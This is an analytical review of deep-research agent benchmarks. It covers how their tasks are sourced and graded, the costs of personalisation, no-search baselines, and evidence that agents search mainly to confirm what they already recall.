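*Personalized Deep Research* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses documents that real people wrote as the standard. Its dataset has four tasks: writing the abstract of a scientific paper, a long Reddit post, a Substack report and a speech. The system gets a short description of the document and the person's earlier writing, and a judge compares its output with the original. The first two tasks have 20 people each, and the other two have five each.

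On abstracts, Gemini's agent scored highest for comprehensiveness, with 6.10 out of 10, but only 5.20 for choosing content to suit the user. The researchers' own system scored 5.82 for comprehensiveness and 7.82 for choice of content. They attribute the difference partly to the commercial agents' reliance on the web, which lacks the user's personal material. Access to that material can't be the whole explanation, because a simpler system that searched only the user's documents scored 6.04 for choice of content.

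A real document is a firmer standard than a model's idea of what someone would like. But it shows how a person writes, which isn't necessarily what they want to read, so the dataset tests ghostwriting better than it tests research for a reader. The supply-chain manager, for example, has never written a marathon plan and wants one that he couldn't have written himself.

### What a good fit can cost

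A report that concentrates on one reader's interests has to leave other things out, and it may lean towards what that reader already believes. There is stronger evidence that tailoring reduces completeness than that it reduces accuracy, and most of the evidence comes from chat models, not research agents. PDR-Bench could have tested this directly, but Liang and colleagues give quality and reliability scores only for the runs with a persona.

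In *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding*, Yoon and Lee (2026) come closest to the missing comparison. They trained a model to rewrite a PDR-Bench request around the user's needs, after checking stored memories and asking a simulated user roughly four questions. An unchanged agent then researched the rewritten request. With OpenAI's agent, the rewriting raised personalisation from 3.70 to 4.35 and quality from 5.43 to 5.56. With OAgents, personalisation rose from 5.05 to 5.70 and quality barely changed. A better fit therefore doesn't have to make a report worse, although it can. A rival method that asked 12 questions also improved personalisation with OAgents, but quality fell from 6.73 to 6.37.

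The quality score covers depth, logic and clarity, but does not measure what a report has left out. In Yoon and Lee's example, a user wants to build a personal brand on social media. Before the rewriting, the agent looked up YouTube, Instagram and US rules on disclosing paid endorsements. Afterwards, it looked up post formats and health-content rules on Xiaohongshu, the Chinese platform that the user prefers. That is clearly more useful, but the searches they print no longer cover disclosing paid endorsements, which a new influencer may well need to know about. Yoon and Lee did not score factual reliability because they think it mainly depends on the agent.

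Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured how many useful options chat models omit when given a user's profile. They combined 100 requests for advice with 50 personas, pooled all the options the models suggested for each request, and marked those useful to each persona. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the useful options without a profile and 34% with one. The share fell by at least 27 percentage points for all 13 models. The missing options were useful to that persona, so sensible tailoring doesn't fully explain the drop. A long report has room for more options than a chat reply, so the loss may be smaller in deep research.

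Users of a research tool had a similar complaint. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built an agent that infers a profile from papers a researcher chooses, then suggests ways to tailor the report. In interviews, 21 computer scientists were satisfied with 73% of its profiles, suggestions and reports. Of the suggestions they disliked, 44% were too narrow and 24% strayed from the question. The team's earlier automatic measures did not detect either problem.

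Results on whether personalisation lowers accuracy are mixed. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that a profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3% in tests of maths, common sense and general knowledge. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had small models play learners who put factual questions to larger ones. The learners' answers were 10.5% less accurate on average when the larger model could draw on a user's chat history. But *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that when users stated a wrong opinion, models became less accurate on philosophy questions by about the same amount with or without personal information. For eight of the nine models, personalisation did not significantly change how often they agreed with the user's mistake.

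The type of question may explain some of this. According to *The Personalization Paradox* (2025), personal information helps most when the right answer depends on who is asking, and mainly adds qualifications when the question is a simple fact look-up. A marathon plan involves both kinds of question, since the manager's weight and travel should change his training schedule but not the length of the race.

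## Taking tasks from experts, real requests and checkable facts

Tasks based on personas invented by a language model may not match what people want to know. Other benchmark designers have tried to avoid this problem by asking specialists for tasks, collecting real requests or starting with facts that a grader can check. Most of them still use a language model at some stage, so the approaches overlap.

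### Specialists and a real mix of topics

For *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) chose topics based on real requests and had specialists write the tasks. They began with 96,147 queries that people had typed into a chatbot with web search, and removed user IDs, IP addresses and session data. The language model DeepSeek-V3 picked out 44,019 queries that called for several rounds of search, some analysis and a report, and sorted them into 22 topics. Du and colleagues divided 100 tasks among the topics in proportion to their share of these queries, with half the tasks in Chinese and half in English. They then invited PhDs and senior practitioners with more than five years' experience in the field to propose tasks, and screened the proposals by hand.

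The best argument for this method is that specialists know which questions in their field are hard and worth asking, and the query counts keep a benchmark from overrepresenting the subjects its makers know. DeepResearchEval gives every domain five personas, so its mix of subjects isn't tied to query counts.

The counts depend on which queries DeepSeek-V3 classified as deep research, though, and its classification was probably generous. It accepted 46% of the queries to a chatbot that people presumably also used for quick facts. Far fewer would probably meet Java and colleagues' threshold of at least ten searches. If many simple queries were accepted, the topic mix describes web search in general better than it describes deep research.

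The 44,019 real queries also determined only how many tasks each topic got, and none of them is itself a task. Du and colleagues asked for tasks that would test the upper limits of what agents can do, rather than tasks that represent what people ask. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *DailyReport* that expert-written tasks tend to be "overprocessed" and unlikely to come up in everyday use.

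### Writing the criteria by hand

Du and colleagues had a language model write the grading criteria. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider this a serious weakness in specialized fields, and had people write every prompt and criterion for their benchmark, *ResearchRubrics*. It has 101 prompts in nine categories, including historical analysis, technical documentation and consumer research. One person drafts a prompt and its criteria, taking ideas from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming. A second person criticises the draft, and the two revise it until they agree. A third reviews the result independently and makes the final changes. Each prompt has 20 to 43 criteria, some of which deduct points for likely mistakes.

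Sharma and colleagues define the experts who wrote their tasks as people with a strong background in science or engineering who are good at designing tasks. These experts chose only domains they were familiar with, but didn't have to specialize in them. Historical analysis is one of the two largest categories, so engineers with an interest in history may well have written some of its tasks.

One advantage of this approach is that prompts can stay vague. In one highly exploratory request, someone wants to change careers to a field with strong future growth and asks what to consider, so the agent has to work out which factors matter. A person writing the criteria can include things a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. A model could suggest these too, but it may leave out the same things as the model that writes the report.

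*OpenJarvis* (2026), a paper on personal AI that uses LiveResearchBench, describes the benchmark as 100 expert-curated tasks from daily life, business and academia that took over 1,500 hours of human work. Sharma and colleagues object that a model wrote the benchmark's grading criteria and people only reviewed them. Reviewers who start from a model's list may correct what is on it without noticing what is missing. Han and colleagues object that the tasks mostly concern the United States.

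### Requests made to Perplexity

Perplexity sells a deep research agent, so it has tens of millions of requests from people who wanted an answer. It used them to build *DRACO*, in which its own product ranks first. The construction has five steps:

1. Perplexity's researchers took a random sample of 1,000 English requests from September and October 2025 that they considered difficult, because the user had reacted badly to an answer or given it a thumbs-down.
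2. A language model reworded the requests to remove personal information and ambiguity. No human analyst saw the originals.
3. A model then added detail in up to six ways: a role for the user, a format for the answer, sources to consult, a longer period, more things to compare and more places.
4. A model filtered out tasks that were too easy, had no clear bounds or lacked success criteria on which several experts would agree.
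5. The researchers drew 100 tasks to match the mix of topics on Perplexity, and in-house experts reviewed them.

The third step changes a request a great deal. One request, already reworded once, asked in 14 words for a comparison of cold-chain transport for medicines, covering reliability without electricity, temperature monitoring, maintenance and cost per dose. The finished task has 65 words and comes from a procurement lead in West Africa, who names two manufacturers and asks about maintenance in Accra, Lagos, Dakar and Abidjan. Another reworded request was about tax-efficient investing with an irregular freelance income, and referred to the user's situation without describing it. In the finished task, the user is a 42-year-old graphic designer in Toronto who earns 95,000 Canadian dollars a year and has children aged 8 and 11. The original request mentioned an education account, which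 hints at children, but the reworded version doesn't mention Toronto or the children's ages.

So a model invented much of these personas too, although it started from real questions. The finding that the tasks need sources from 40 countries is also hard to interpret, since the model may have introduced some of those countries when it added places. Perplexity's researchers acknowledge that adding detail risks over-specifying the tasks and reducing the natural variety of users' requests.

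The result can look very much like a DeepResearchEval task. Suppose a Perplexity user asks whether veggie burgers are healthier than beef. A model following the third step could turn the user into a dietitian, ask for a comparative table, name some food-label databases, specify the past five years, and add several brands and the EU. That is close to the plant-based meat task that GPT-5-mini wrote for an invented person. Starting from a real person's question still has some value, but it is hard to tell from the final wording that the task began that way.

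Perplexity has an interest in the outcome, and the benchmark's design may both hurt and help it. Choosing requests that had left Perplexity's own users dissatisfied should make the benchmark harder for its product. The researchers also sent a task back for revision if Perplexity scored above 90% on it, which happened to about 45% of the tasks. But they chose the six kinds of detail by looking at which requests turn out well on Perplexity, so the finished tasks may have the form that suits its agent best. A benchmark built the same way from requests to Google or OpenAI would show whether this matters.

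### Crowd workers and trending topics

Researchers without a popular product have to get requests some other way. For *LIFESEARCH*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Tencent hired crowd workers to write them. They call these requests "real-user query seeds", which overstates how real they are, because somebody paid to write a request may not need the answer. The 203 finished tasks, about half in Chinese and half in English, cover seven areas of work and daily life.

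Their filter drops requests that have nothing to do with search, requests that are unclear or incomplete, and requests that assume a recent event without naming it, such as a question about why a certain company's share price has surged recently. People often ask questions like this, and an agent could usually find the event with a search or two, but the answers are hard to grade because the right one depends on the week the question is asked.

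A model then removes anything that isn't research, such as instructions to save a file, send an email, run a script or read an attached document. It must otherwise keep the original wording, tone and sentence structure, so the editing is much lighter than Perplexity's. It still excludes a common kind of request, to combine web research with the user's own documents. If someone attached a rental contract and asked about local housing law, only the question about the law would remain.

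Human annotators then make the remaining requests harder. They split each one into two to four subtasks and add requirements that test about two of four abilities: planning a search, combining sources, resolving conflicts and handling uncertainty. They then rewrite the result as a natural request. In one finished task, someone with application spreadsheets due that week wants tuition fees, admitted students' grades and SAT scores for two American universities. The person also asks for official data first, with two named websites only as backups, and wants conflicts, gaps and non-standard ranges flagged. Unlike the rest of the request, these instructions sound more like the annotator than a real applicant.

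Only nine of the 203 tasks are in the category of everyday facts, although the benchmark has "life" in its name. The other six categories, such as financial markets, company research and tools for developers, are mostly about work.

DailyReport's 150 tasks are closer to daily life. Han and colleagues collected trending posts and their comments from Facebook, Reddit, Twitter and three Chinese platforms (Weibo, Xiaohongshu and Zhihu). Annotators identified what commenters seemed to want to know, and writers turned this into tasks. Two-thirds of the tasks mainly require finding facts, and the rest require more analysis. One task from the admissions season was to list the Chinese universities in the top 100 of a world ranking, with their strengths and weaknesses.

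This method is cheap and produces current questions, but it only finds ones that many people discuss in public. The annotators also discard topics that are unsafe, ambiguous or too narrow. A question from someone with a rare illness or an eviction notice is unlikely to trend, and the annotators would probably reject it as too narrow if it did. Invented personas also tend to leave these people out.

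### Eight companies and eight questions

Researchers who start from checkable facts worry less about who is asking. They argue that a score can't be trusted unless a grader can tell whether an answer is right. The strictest example is DEEPWEB-BENCH, in which agents fill in grids of eight entities by eight questions.

Xie and colleagues had domain experts build each grid. An expert first chooses an industry and eight comparable companies or products, including some that publish little, so that "not available" is sometimes the right answer. The expert then writes eight questions. One requires a published figure, and four require a figure the agent must calculate from several others. One tests whether the agent can handle conflicting or missing sources, and two involve a scenario or projection. A specification for each question fixes the period, unit and tolerance. Experts reject a draft question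 if an agent could look up most of the answers, or if someone in the industry wouldn't make that comparison.

Each of the 64 reference answers includes its sources and calculation. Official filings take priority, followed by research firms, reputable media, and then blogs and forums. A final audit checks the links, units and arithmetic. The answers cite an average of 3.2 web pages each.

One question is how much of the Chinese carmaker BYD's operating profit is exposed to the EU's tariff on Chinese electric cars. The reference answer multiplies 45,000 cars by an average price of 250,000 yuan, for revenue of 11.25 billion yuan. A 17% tariff on that is 1.91 billion yuan, or a little over 7% of BYD's operating profit of 26 billion. The accepted range is 6% to 9%.

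An analyst could reasonably disagree with this answer. If BYD passed half of the tariff on to buyers, its exposure would be less than 4%, well outside the range. Specifying that BYD absorbs the whole cost would rule this out, but the agent would then no longer have to decide what to assume, which is a large part of an analyst's job.

Another example doesn't add up. The reference answer for BYD's gross profit per vehicle is 38,200 yuan, with a range of 35,000 to 42,000. Xie and colleagues derive it from car revenue of 602 billion yuan, a gross margin of 20.2% and 4.27 million deliveries. But those numbers give about 28,500 yuan:

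602 billion × 0.202 ÷ 4.27 million ≈ 28,500

They report that GPT-5.5 erred by using the whole company's revenue of 777 billion yuan, but that calculation gives about 36,800, which is inside the accepted range. Their error may be only in the write-up and not in the data the grader used. In a way it supports their case for checkable answers, because anyone can find it with a calculator, while a score of 7 out of 10 for insight can't be checked like this. It also shows that a reference answer can be wrong, in which case a consistent grader will mark correct answers down every time.

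### Growing a simple question into a research task

Building grids takes a lot of expert time. In August 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues published an automatic way of making tasks with checkable parts. They start with simple factual questions from an existing collection, such as who owns the rights to Rubik's Cube, and have GPT-5.5 make each one harder in rounds. The model plays three roles:

- The Explorer answers the current question using search tools, and keeps a record of everything it finds.
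- The Formalizer turns the useful findings into a graph of research steps, with arrows from each step to those that depend on it. Every step has checkpoints, which are facts or conclusions that a good report should contain.
- The Challenger looks for findings that the graph doesn't use yet, and writes a harder question that needs them.

In symbols, the next question qₜ₊₁ covers

I(qₜ₊₁) = I(Gₜ) ∪ Cₜ, where Cₜ ⊆ I(trajₜ) \ I(Gₜ)

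Here I(·) is the information in its argument, Gₜ is the graph after round t, trajₜ is the Explorer's record of that round, and Cₜ is the set of unused findings the Challenger chose. Because Cₜ comes from what the Explorer has already found, the harder question should still be answerable. The process stops when the graph has not changed for two rounds in a row.

For Rubik's Cube, the questions expanded to cover ownership history, competing puzzles and differences in rights between countries. The average task took 14 rounds and 265 tool calls, and ended with about 21 steps and 105 checkpoints. Wang, Chen and colleagues kept the 500 tasks with the most steps.

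The grading weights are also calculated from the graph, so nobody has to choose them. The final conclusions share a weight of 1 equally. Each step then passes a copy of its weight back to the steps it depends on, divided equally among them, and the program scales the total to 1. A fact that supports more of the report therefore counts for more. Suppose a small graph has two conclusions, one on the history of ownership and one on how protection differs between countries. Both depend on the identity of the current owner, and the second also depends on a court ruling. The conclusions start with 0.5 each. The owner's identity gets 0.5 from the first and 0.25 from the second, and the ruling gets 0.25 from the second. These add up to 2, so the final weights are 0.25 for each conclusion, 0.375 for the owner's identity and 0.125 for the ruling.

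Three senior researchers reviewed 100 of the tasks on eleven questions, such as whether the task is meaningful and hard enough. On each question, they rated at least 98% of the tasks "good" and none "poor". These ratings are much higher than those DeepResearchEval's seven experts gave its tasks, and may be too high. The researchers also confirmed all 10,695 checkpoints as reliable, and the review took 182 hours in total. If that time includes the checkpoints, they had about a minute for each, which is hardly enough to open a source and find the relevant passage.

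The process can also drift away from anything a person would want. Another starting question, about where hospitals store dead bodies, grew to cover legal rules, overcrowding, transfers between hospitals and temporary storage. A hospital manager might need all of that, but the Challenger picked these directions because the Explorer had come across them. When a task is built from an invented persona, the model at least has a reason for asking the question.

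### What checkable tasks leave out

To turn the commuter's bike request into a task with checkable answers, an expert could list eight bikes and ask for the weight, price, lowest gear and five other properties of each. A perfectly completed grid would be useful, but the commuter would still have to choose a bike. The agent wouldn't have had to find the eight candidates, notice that the stairs matter more than the top speed, or judge whether a lighter frame is worth another €300. In DEEPWEB-BENCH, the agent returns 64 short records instead of a report. Java and colleagues would accept that, since they don't consider a long report essential to deep research.

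Some kinds of evidence also disappear. A good answer about the bike might mention that several owners on a forum complain about rust after one winter. DEEPWEB-BENCH gives such sources its lowest rank, although owners may know more than the manufacturer about this question.

Benchmarks based on real requests have a milder version of the same problem, because they also need grading. Perplexity keeps only tasks for which several experts would agree on what makes a good answer, so it probably drops questions that divide experts. Wang, Jin and colleagues handle this better. When a task asks for a recommendation, their criteria test whether the report compares the options and respects the user's constraints, so reports can make different choices and still score well. About 40% of all their criteria still name a specific number, event or document.

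### The sources compared

| Source of tasks | Realism | Coverage | Human work | Renewal | Grading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented personas (DeepResearchEval) | Unknown; nobody has to want the answer | Ten domains in equal shares | Experts check and rank the tasks | Easy, but needs another ranking | Open reports; a model writes some criteria |
| Specialists (Du and colleagues) | Plausible at work, less so at home | 22 topics in line with user queries | Specialists write 100 tasks | Needs the specialists again | Open reports; a model writes the criteria |
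| Other skilled writers (Sharma and colleagues) | Good; allows vague requests | Nine categories, fairly even | About 28 hours per task | Slow | People write the criteria |
| Requests to a product (*DRACO*) | Real needs with invented details | Topics of one company's users, in English | Experts write the criteria with a model's help | Easy for the tasks, slow for the criteria | About 39 criteria per task |
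| Crowd workers (Wang, Jin and colleagues) | Human requests that annotators made harder | Seven areas, mostly work | About 22 hours per task | Slow | About 20 criteria per task |
| Trending topics (Han and colleagues) | Good for public questions | 35 categories; no private problems | A little over three hours per task | Easy | A model drafts the criteria and people refine them |
| Company data (Xie and colleagues) | Good for analysts | Industries only | Experts prepare 64 answers per task | Slow | Easiest |
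| Grown questions (Wang, Chen and colleagues) | Doubtful | 31 topics | Review only | Automatic, but uses a lot of computing | About 105 checkpoints per task |

Most of the human hours go into deciding what a good answer contains rather than thinking of questions. Sharma and colleagues needed over 2,800 hours for 2,593 criteria, and Wang, Jin and colleagues needed over 4,500 hours for 4,014. Both averaged a little more than an hour per criterion, including the time spent writing the tasks. Han and colleagues, who had a model draft the criteria, needed about eight minutes per criterion. Inventing personas therefore saves money on writing questions, which is the cheaper part of the job. DeepResearchEval is inexpensive mainly because a model also writes the task-specific criteria, and its designers could keep most of that saving if they took their questions from real people.

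The best source of tasks depends on the purpose. Someone choosing an agent to work on company accounts would learn most from DEEPWEB-BENCH. For general use, real requests with criteria written by people seem best, as long as the requests are rewritten as lightly as in LIFESEARCH's first round of editing. Invented personas are most useful for subjects for which nobody has collected requests, or for producing new tasks every month.

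None of these benchmarks is a good test of whether an agent asks the right clarifying question, though vague requests often call for one. In LIFESEARCH, OpenAI's and ByteDance's models sometimes asked for clarification, but nobody was there to reply, so the run could end without a report to grade.

### Whether the source changes the ranking

The realism of tasks matters less if agents rank in the same order on tasks from every source. The closest thing to a test of this is *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark from MiroMind, which makes deep research agents. For half of its 70 text-only tasks, a model studied requests that people made during internal testing of MiroMind's product and wrote new ones with a similar range of topics and difficulty. For the other half, a model read recent headlines on 12 topics and wrote requests in the role of a persona, such as an analyst or a journalist. MiroMind's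 team tested 13 systems and found that the user-derived tasks were consistently harder, but that the systems' ranking was stable across the two halves.

This is mildly reassuring about DeepResearchEval, but the two halves are too alike to settle the question. A model wrote all the tasks, so none is in a user's own words. The model also saw examples of anonymised real requests when it wrote the persona tasks, while DeepResearchEval's model did not. MiroMind also has an interest in the result, since one of its agents ranks first.

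The ranking of agents with close scores may depend on the mix of tasks. In DRACO, Claude Opus 4.6 with search tools is less than one point ahead of Gemini's agent overall. Claude is well ahead on law and medicine, while Gemini does better on technology and personal assistance. A source with more technology requests and fewer legal ones would probably reverse their order.

The wording of a task also affects scores. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave agents each task in three forms: the full question with all its hints, a short everyday version, and a bare title. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked first with the full question, at 0.86, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored slightly higher than it with the other two. MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 0.67 with the full question to 0.42 with the short version. The grading criteria were the same for all three forms, so a report could lose points for leaving out an aspect that wasn't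 in the short version. Still, if Perplexity's rewriting makes requests more explicit, it may favour agents that follow detailed instructions well over those that can work out what a vague user needs.

Comparing the published leaderboards doesn't help much. Gemini's agent scored higher than Perplexity's in DeepResearch Bench and lower in DRACO, but the products, the criteria and the judge all changed between the two benchmarks.

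A better experiment would start with several hundred people willing to publish a research request they were going to make anyway. Each request would lead to four tasks on the same topic: the request in its original words, a version rewritten with Perplexity's method, a task written by a model for an invented persona, and one written by a specialist. The same dozen agents would attempt all the tasks in the same week. Graders would write the criteria without knowing where a task came from, and the people who made the requests would also rank the reports they got.

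With few tasks, chance alone can change the ranking of agents with similar scores. Suppose the gap between two agents varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. Over 35 tasks, the number from each source in MiroEval, the average gap has a standard error of 20/√35, or about 3.4 points, so a six-point lead could easily be luck. With 400 tasks, the standard error is one point.

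The researchers could then check whether the agents' rankings agree as well across the four versions as they do between two random halves of a single version. If they do, the source of the tasks makes no detectable difference to the ranking, and invented personas are good enough for ranking agents. If the ranking changed between the original requests and the rewritten ones, that would suggest the rewriting was the cause. If it changed only between the rewritten requests and the invented ones, the model probably guessed wrongly about what people want to know.

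## Do the tasks need retrieval? What a no-search baseline shows

A task tests search only if an agent has to search to do it well, whether it comes from an invented dietitian or a real one. Language models are trained on a lot of text about nutrition. If a model can write a good report on plant-based meat without search tools, a good report from an agent is weak evidence that the agent found anything by searching.

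Researchers check this with a no-search baseline. Some of them use the result as a filter and throw out the tasks on which the model does well. Others publish it next to the score with tools, and the difference is the search gain:

search gain = score with search − score without search

An agent that scores 70 with search and 20 without it has a search gain of 50 points. An agent that scores 70 and 60 has a gain of only 10, so it would have earned most of its score without searching. In DeepResearchEval, Wang and colleagues use the no-search baseline to decide which tasks to keep and don't publish it as a score, so the baseline can't show this difference.

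### How DeepResearchEval filters its tasks

The search necessity filter consists of two prompts to GPT-5-mini. In the first, the model gets a task and the persona's background, so that it can pitch its answer at the right level, and answers from its existing knowledge alone. Wang and colleagues tell it to be as detailed and complete as possible, not to invent figures, dates or facts, and to say where its knowledge may be out of date.

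With the second prompt, GPT-5-mini grades that answer for accuracy, completeness, depth, timeliness, structure and professionalism, which here means meeting the standard expected in the persona's job. The prompt includes the task, the persona's background and GPT-5-mini's earlier note on the task's main challenges. GPT-5-mini is told to pay special attention to words such as "latest" and "current", and to whether more searching would improve the answer. It returns several scores between 0 and 1, a list of what is missing or outdated, and a yes or no on whether the task requires search. Wang and colleagues then drop the tasks whose no-search answers got high quality scores.

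For the plant-based meat task, GPT-5-mini could probably explain the NOVA system, list common additives, warn that many of the products are salty and recommend reading the label. It couldn't give the sodium content of a particular burger as of 15 August 2025, and its answer would have to include that limitation. The grader would presumably mark the answer down for timeliness and keep the task. That seems right, since old sodium figures would be of little use.

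### Why the filter may keep too much

The filter's overall effectiveness is harder to judge because Wang and colleagues don't report how many tasks it removed or the quality-score cutoff for removing a task. The prompts show part of how the grader works, which points to a few likely problems.

The prompt gives the grader no search tool, so it has to judge accuracy and timeliness using only what it learned in training. The grader is also the model that wrote the answer. This suggests that it will miss errors that come from false information it learned, as well as anything that changed after its training. It might therefore accept a confident but outdated answer, and the filter would wrongly drop a task that needs search.

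The opposite mistake looks more likely, though. In the sample output that Wang and colleagues give the grader, the overall quality is already "low", the timeliness score is 0.1 and the task is marked as requiring search. The last field must contain 150 to 200 words on why search is needed and what is missing, but there is no field for why search might not be needed. Models tend to follow examples closely, so this format probably pushes the grader towards keeping tasks, although only a rerun with a neutral sample would show by how much.

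Dates also make a task more likely to be judged as needing search. Wang and colleagues asked for a date in most tasks, and the answering model has to acknowledge where its knowledge stops, so a no-search answer to a task about August 2025 will fail on timeliness almost by design. This too is an inference from the prompts. A request to compare the philosophies of three famous investors hardly needs search. If "as of August 2025" were added, the same request would probably be judged to need it, even though most of a good answer would be the same.

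The no-search baseline used a small model, GPT-5-mini. A larger model could probably answer from memory some of the 155 tasks that GPT-5-mini couldn't, and several of the nine systems that Wang and colleagues tested run on larger models.

*Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) gets around this problem by applying the filter separately to each model it tests. Each model first answered the questions several times without search, and any question it got right at least once was excluded from that model's test. On sets with short reference answers, an answer counted as right if its word-overlap score was above 0.5. This removes the questions each model can answer without search, but the models are then tested on slightly different sets of questions, which makes a leaderboard hard to interpret.

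### The filter wears out

A no-search filter reflects what models could answer when it was applied, so it can go out of date. For *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), researchers wrote questions about a collection of documents and removed the ones that leading models could answer from memory, which left 246. They found that the models had memorised a surprising range of historical financial statistics. By the time they wrote up the work, newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could answer some of the remaining questions from memory as well.

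DeepResearchEval's tasks should become answerable without search sooner, because many of them ask about the months before August 2025. Those months were recent for GPT-5-mini, but a model built a year later can learn about them in training. Nobody has rerun the filter on the 100 published tasks with a current model, so the number that would still pass is unknown.

Filters of this kind are still standard. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes dropping questions that a model could answer without search tools, on the grounds that the answers probably appear often on the internet. A second test kept a question if a strong model solved it clearly more often than a weak one, or if the weak model never solved it. *MiroEval* uses nearly the same two-step procedure as DeepResearchEval, in which a model answers without search and a separate call grades the answer. It describes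 this as the most discriminative of its filters, so the method can remove many tasks, at least for some benchmarks.

The more important gap in DeepResearchEval is that the filter considers accuracy and timeliness, but the judge that scores the quality of the nine systems' reports is told to ignore factual correctness, which a separate fact-checker handles. A task may therefore need search for a correct answer but not for a high score for quality. Results for a model with no search tools would show whether this happens, but Wang and colleagues don't include any.

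### How much of BrowseComp models know already

The fullest published baselines are for questions with short answers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) starts by asking whether agents really search or just use the web to check what they already believe. It tested six models without any tools on four benchmarks, including GAIA, BrowseComp and a Chinese version of BrowseComp. It gave each model four tries at each question and counted a question as solved if at least one answer was right, a measure called pass@4.

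Without tools, scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5% on BrowseComp, which is surprisingly high for such a hard benchmark. However, a model trained on thousands of biographies may be able to name the short-lived 1990s television series without looking through any lists. Some answers may also have leaked into training data, although the researchers think broad world knowledge would be enough to produce these scores.

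One objection is that pass@4 rewards guessing. The researchers told the models to make their best guess when uncertain, the opposite of DeepResearchEval's instruction. A question a model got right once in four tries counts as much as one it got right every time. MiniMax's average accuracy per try could therefore be from 11.1% (a quarter of 44.5%) to 44.5%, so a user who asked it once would often get a wrong answer.

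Pass@4 is still a reasonable choice for testing whether the tasks need retrieval. There are too many television series for a blind guess to work, so a correct guess shows that the model knew something relevant. An agent with search tools can also check several guesses in turn, so if one of its first four is right, it only has to verify that answer.

### Two models with similar totals

The researchers also ran the models with search tools, and the results show what a single score can hide.

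| | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp without tools (pass@4) | 44.5 | 20.4 |
| Search gain | 28.5 | 49.4 |
| BrowseComp with tools (pass@4) | 73.0 | 69.8 |
| Gain as a share of the possible gain | 51% | 62% |

MiniMax could earn well over half of its total score from memory, while DeepSeek needed the tools to earn most of its score. On a leaderboard, the two models would look about equally good at searching.

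The 21-point gap in search gain overstates the difference between the models, because MiniMax had less room to improve. It starts at 44.5 and can gain at most 55.5 points, while DeepSeek starts at 20.4 and can gain 79.6. MiniMax achieved 51% of its possible gain and DeepSeek 62%, a difference of 11 points. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because the questions that MiniMax couldn't answer from memory may be the harder ones.

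In the no-search runs, the researchers also switched off DeepSeek's "thinking", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but left MiniMax's at its default. If DeepSeek did reason at length in the search runs, as seems likely, some of its 49.4 points come from the reasoning rather than the web. Measuring the gain from search alone would require changing only the tools between runs.

### Searching for a guess

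A high score without tools doesn't prove that an agent relies on memory when it has tools. *LiveBrowseComp* tests for such reliance in two further experiments, both using BrowseComp-Plus, a fixed set of documents for BrowseComp questions with labels showing which documents support each answer.

In one experiment, the researchers removed every supporting document and left only irrelevant and misleading ones, so the agents could search as usual but never find confirmation. Average pass@4 across the six models was 26.1% without any tools and 6.2% with this search. All six models did worse with the search, and MiniMax fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The researchers conclude that the agents use search mainly to confirm their own ideas, and that they drop even a correct idea if nothing confirms it.

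The experiment is artificial, since a real search engine rarely hides every page that supports an answer and keeps all the misleading ones. A bigger problem is that the instructions changed along with the documents. Without tools, the models had to commit to a best guess, while the default instructions for the search agents were to cross-check credible sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that considers the right series, finds no support for it and declines to name it has followed those instructions, but it scores zero. Most people who pay for research would want that behaviour. The fall from 26.1% to 6.2% shows that the agents gave up many correct answers, but in some cases the reason may have been caution rather than confusion. Running both conditions with the same instruction to guess would separate the two.

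The other experiment is more natural because all the documents were available. The researchers traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries drew on the model's own reasoning rather than a page it had retrieved, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds. After a failed search, the agents often just reworded the query. They also made little use of the supporting documents they found. The researchers counted a document as used if its evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within three rounds. By that measure, the four models they report used between 24.7% and 32.2% of the supporting evidence they retrieved.

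In the commuter's case, an agent like this would recall a particular light bike, search for reviews of it, and then do the same with the next bike it recalled. If a page recommended a better bike that was new to the agent, the agent might not search for that bike.

Tracing queries is imperfect because a query can come from both the agent's own reasoning and what it has read. For example, an agent might read that a series ran for six episodes, reason that the network probably cancelled it, and search for cancelled series. The 60% figure probably includes some good deductions of this sort. The low use of evidence is harder to explain away, and I would give it more weight than the collapse in the artificial experiment.

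Some researchers forbid the use of memory. The main prompt in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) requires the agent to base its answer solely on retrieved documents and cite them. This should improve the citations, but an agent could still think of an answer first and then look for a document that agrees, and the final report would look the same either way.

### Questions about the past 90 days

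*LiveBrowseComp* addresses this problem by asking about facts too recent to be in models' training data. The benchmark has 335 questions, each depending on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built it. They collected candidate facts from six databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. They then removed facts that might still change, such as box-office totals, and famous events, which developers may add to a model within days.

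Human annotators wrote the questions. In one, the solver must name a film about diaspora from its two production companies, one of which shares its name with a 1970s budgeting method that starts every cycle from zero. The answer is an eight-minute documentary drama released in March 2026. Three other annotators then tried to solve each question with a search engine, and the researchers discarded it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. Verifiers also looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and the researchers discarded the question if every recent page had a substitute.

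Without tools, all the tested models scored below 2%. With tools, eleven models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% over four tries, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The researchers report a drop of 25 to 40 points, but in their results the drop ranges from 13.8 to 35.8 points and averages about 29. Nine of the eleven models lost more than 25 points.

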